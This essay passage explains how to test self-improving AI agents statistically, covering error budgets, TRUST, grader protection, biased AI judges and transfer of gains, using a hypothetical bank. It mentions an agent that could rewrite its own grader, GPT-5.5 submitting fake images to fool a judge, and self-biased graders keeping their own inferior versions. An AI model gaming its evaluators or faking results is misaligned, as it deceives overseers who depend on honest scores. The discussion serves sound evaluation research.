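Newer systems can revise more of themselves. In the Darwin machine, people wrote the procedure an agent follows to come up with its next change, and the agent can't alter it. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version in which the agent can alter that procedure, and which also works on tasks other than coding. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents another coding agent that improves itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) applies similar ideas to the design of optimization algorithms. A change to the improvement procedure is harder to test than a new editing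 tool, because its value appears only in the agents it later produces.

### A hundred useless edits

Suppose the bank's agent proposes 100 edits to its own instructions, none of which makes any difference. The bank tests each edit at the 5 percent level, so each has a 5 percent chance of passing. On average, five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 99.4 percent. If five pass, the agent's log will list five tested improvements even though its forecasts are no better.

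Now suppose that ten of the 100 edits help, and that the test detects a helpful edit 80 percent of the time. Eight helpful edits will pass, along with 4.5 of the 90 useless ones, so more than a third of the accepted edits will be useless. Earlier, one positive trial made Ana 87 percent confident in a course. It would make her only 64 percent confident in one of these edits, because a smaller share of them help.

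The problem gets worse if the agent takes the same test every time. Suppose every version truly solves half of all tasks of a certain kind, and the bank scores 100 versions on 200 tasks. If luck affects each version independently, the best will score about 59 percent. If the agent then studies its mistakes on those 200 tasks and bases its next edits on them, its score can keep rising without any improvement on new applications.

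Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the total error by giving the system an error budget for its whole life. With a budget of 5 percent, they can set the level for the k-th test at

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

The first edit then has to pass a test at the 2.5 percent level, the second at 0.83 percent and the tenth at 0.045 percent. However many edits the system tests, these levels never add up to more than 5 percent. The chance of making at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the chances of making each one, so the system has at least a 95 percent chance of never accepting an edit that fails to improve it.

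This holds only if each test is valid on its own. The system may use some tasks to find a promising edit, but it must then freeze the edit and test it on fresh samples. In one demonstration, the researchers applied the rule to a program that classifies images. The first change raised its accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 samples and passed easily. A second change had appeared to raise accuracy by 0.4 points during development. On new samples, it corrected 401 errors but introduced 405, so the system kept the old program.

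A strict budget also blocks helpful edits. If the bank divided its 5 percent equally among 100 edits, it would test each at the 0.05 percent level. With the same number of tasks per test, the chance of detecting a helpful edit would fall from 80 to about 21 percent, and the bank would adopt two of the ten helpful edits instead of eight. To restore the 80 percent chance, it would need nearly three times as many tasks for every edit.

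In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on a numerical problem with known answers, a system that adopted edits after a quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful edit in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. With the error budget, none of the runs did, and the final results were slightly better, but the tests took about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each edit properly at the ordinary 5 percent level also produced no errors and took fewer evaluations than using the budget, so the improvement in this experiment came from proper testing rather than from the shared budget.

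Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a looser limit. Their method, TRUST, tries to limit the share of accepted edits that are bad, so a system that has already made nine good changes can take a little more risk on the tenth. They compared it with other rules on three sets of tasks and two language models, with 30 rounds in each run. The table shows their average results.

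| Rule for accepting an edit | Accepted edits that were no improvement | Good edits accepted | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 |
| Separate test for each edit | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| Wu and colleagues' budget, looser test | 0% | under 1% | 2.8 |
| Wu and colleagues' budget, stricter test | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 |

The two versions of Wu and colleagues' rule met their guarantee by accepting almost no edits, only three in all the runs combined. More surprisingly, the system in the first row, which accepted every edit that raised its score, made almost as much progress as TRUST. Nearly half the edits it accepted were no improvement, but it also accepted far more of the good ones. Its progress was less steady. Its worst decline averaged about five points per run, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. This would matter little in a laboratory,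 but a bank using the system during such a decline would make worse loans until the system recovered.

TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings in this experiment, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30 percent of accepted edits will lower the true score by ten points or more. It doesn't limit smaller losses, which can add up. Five edits that each lower the score by four points wouldn't violate the guarantee, but together they would lower it by twenty. Wu and colleagues mention that researchers have studied this kind of decline in medical software, where it is called bio-creep.

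Gao and colleagues also demand more evidence when a test question has come up before. Without this correction, 23 percent of the edits accepted in one setting were not improvements. The share was 10 percent with a mild correction and zero with a stronger one. These figures come from only a few runs, and the researchers don't yet know how to work out from data how strong the correction should be.

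The bank can have both a strict rule and a free search. It could let the agent try any edit on old files, including edits that lower its score for a while, and save the strict test for versions that are about to judge real applications. Far fewer versions would need that test, so each could have a larger share of the error budget.

### Who grades the work?

All these rules depend on the score being trustworthy. Wu and colleagues therefore put the tests, the test data and the record of the error budget in a part of the system that the agent can't edit. If the agent could rewrite the grader, it would be in the same position as Roxanne, who used her fuel gauge's own readings to check its accuracy. A change to the grader has to be justified by something other than the old grader.

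Coding tasks are easy to protect in this way, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Much other work has no such check, and scores on easily graded tasks may not predict how well a model does it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its benchmark index.

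Companies often ask a language model to grade such work, but models can be biased toward their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater ability did not reduce this bias and could increase it. A biased agent that graded its own revisions might reject people's improvements and keep its own inferior versions.

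A grader can also become less accurate as the system it grades changes. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tested whether AI judges could replace people in scoring freelance projects done by AI agents. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, judges that the center had calibrated on older models overrated GPT-5.5 by nearly three times and Opus 4.8 by about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The judges still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so they may be good enough for choosing between two versions. But if newer versions fool an old judge more often, a system could appear to improve with every revision while the quality of its work stayed the same.

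Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to estimate how much of the company's AI research and development work Claude led. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) put the share at 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI had divided the work, and a separate Claude grader rated how far AI had taken over.

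Using a separate grader prevents some errors, but two copies of one model are likely to share others. If the grader inflates its ratings by a similar factor every month, the 26 percent is too high but the steep rise is real. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such figures. A simpler check would be for people to rate 400 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. That would give an independent estimate with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

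Where researchers can measure results, these are better evidence than ratings. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. METR could measure the newer model's help by the program's running time, without relying on anyone's estimate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye say that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can. They report a similar test of whether AI agents can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the improvement.

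### Does what a machine learns carry over?

Ana's bank would want an agent that had improved on restaurants to do better with bakeries too. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by running their best agents under new conditions. The agent that had evolved with one language model also outperformed the first agent when both used other models. It solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the first agent solved 19.0 percent. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0 and 23.0 percent.

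Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the other way. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, nearly as many as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, only 4.5 points more than the initial agent. On a test of about 200 tasks, a gain that small could be luck. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their system acquires general skills, but the first result supports this much better than the second.

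These experiments changed the code around a model, but other researchers have trained the model itself to reason differently. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to simulated travelers whose tastes they had to infer from earlier choices. A good Bayesian learns something from every choice, but the models improved little after the first. The researchers then trained them to imitate an ideal Bayesian program, including the wrong guesses it made while it still had little information. This worked better than training them on the correct answers, and the models also got better at recommending hotels and online shopping products.

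People who watched gumballs come out of an urn learned something they could use on quite different problems, and Qiu's models may have done the same. But flights, hotels and products all involve guessing a customer's tastes from past choices, so applying a lesson from one to another is more like Ana going from restaurants to bakeries than like people going from gumballs to choosing a college.

Forecasting is a harder test, provided that the events happened after the model's training data ended. A model trained on reports of a bankruptcy can "forecast" it perfectly. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events, and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. They then tested it on later questions, where it was about as accurate as o1, one of the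 leading models of the time, and better calibrated. The model can't have learned the answers to these questions from its trainers, but it could still have learned habits that suit the kinds of questions people bet on, which differ from the kinds a bank asks.

### What is easier with machines, and what is harder

The bank can keep an exact copy of its old agent, which Ana couldn't do with her old judgment once she had learned the closure rate. The bank can then give both versions the same tasks. Suppose that on 10 percent of tasks the new version succeeds where the old one fails, and on 5 percent the reverse happens. With about 460 shared tasks, the bank would have an 80 percent chance of detecting this improvement. If it gave each version a separate set, each set would need nearly 1,600 tasks. An agent can finish either number in days. If the new version later performs worse than expected,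 the bank can restore the old one.

But because testing is so easy, a program can take the same quiz 10,000 times and adjust its method after each attempt, which few people would do. It may end up with a method that works on that quiz and little else.

Copies of an AI system also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that fifty loan officers each misjudge a certain kind of loan by 14 points, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic, independently of one another. The average of their forecasts will typically be off by only about two points. If the bank replaces them with fifty copies of one agent that is 14 points too optimistic, the average will be off by 14 points, and no copy will disagree with the others. A worse method therefore does more harm when every copy uses it, so the bank should ask for more evidence before it changes them all at once.

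Some findings from research on people apply directly to AI systems because they are about tests. Luck inflates the best of many scores, whether students or programs took the test. A grader that would report success however the test-taker performed provides no evidence of success. A test containing only bad applications rewards mere caution in people and AI agents alike.

Findings about how people learn are only analogies here, though they are useful for deciding what to test. The average effect of 0.26 for training against biases was measured in students, so the bank can't use it to predict how a new set of instructions will affect its agent. The rate at which people lose what a course taught them doesn't apply to a program, which stays the same until somebody changes it. Models' preference for their own work resembles the bias blind spot, but the two may have different causes, so evidence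 for that preference has to come from tests on models rather than from the experiments on Stanford students.

The bank could run a final trial of its agent without risking any money. The old and new versions would both make a forecast for each new application, and the bank would use only the old version's forecast in its decisions. If their scores had a correlation of 0.9, about 500 applications would be enough to detect a 10 percent improvement, and fifty officers handle that many in less than a month. The bank would then have to wait a year to learn which restaurants had closed. The agent might propose hundreds of further edits in that time, and the bank would have no outcomes to judge them by.
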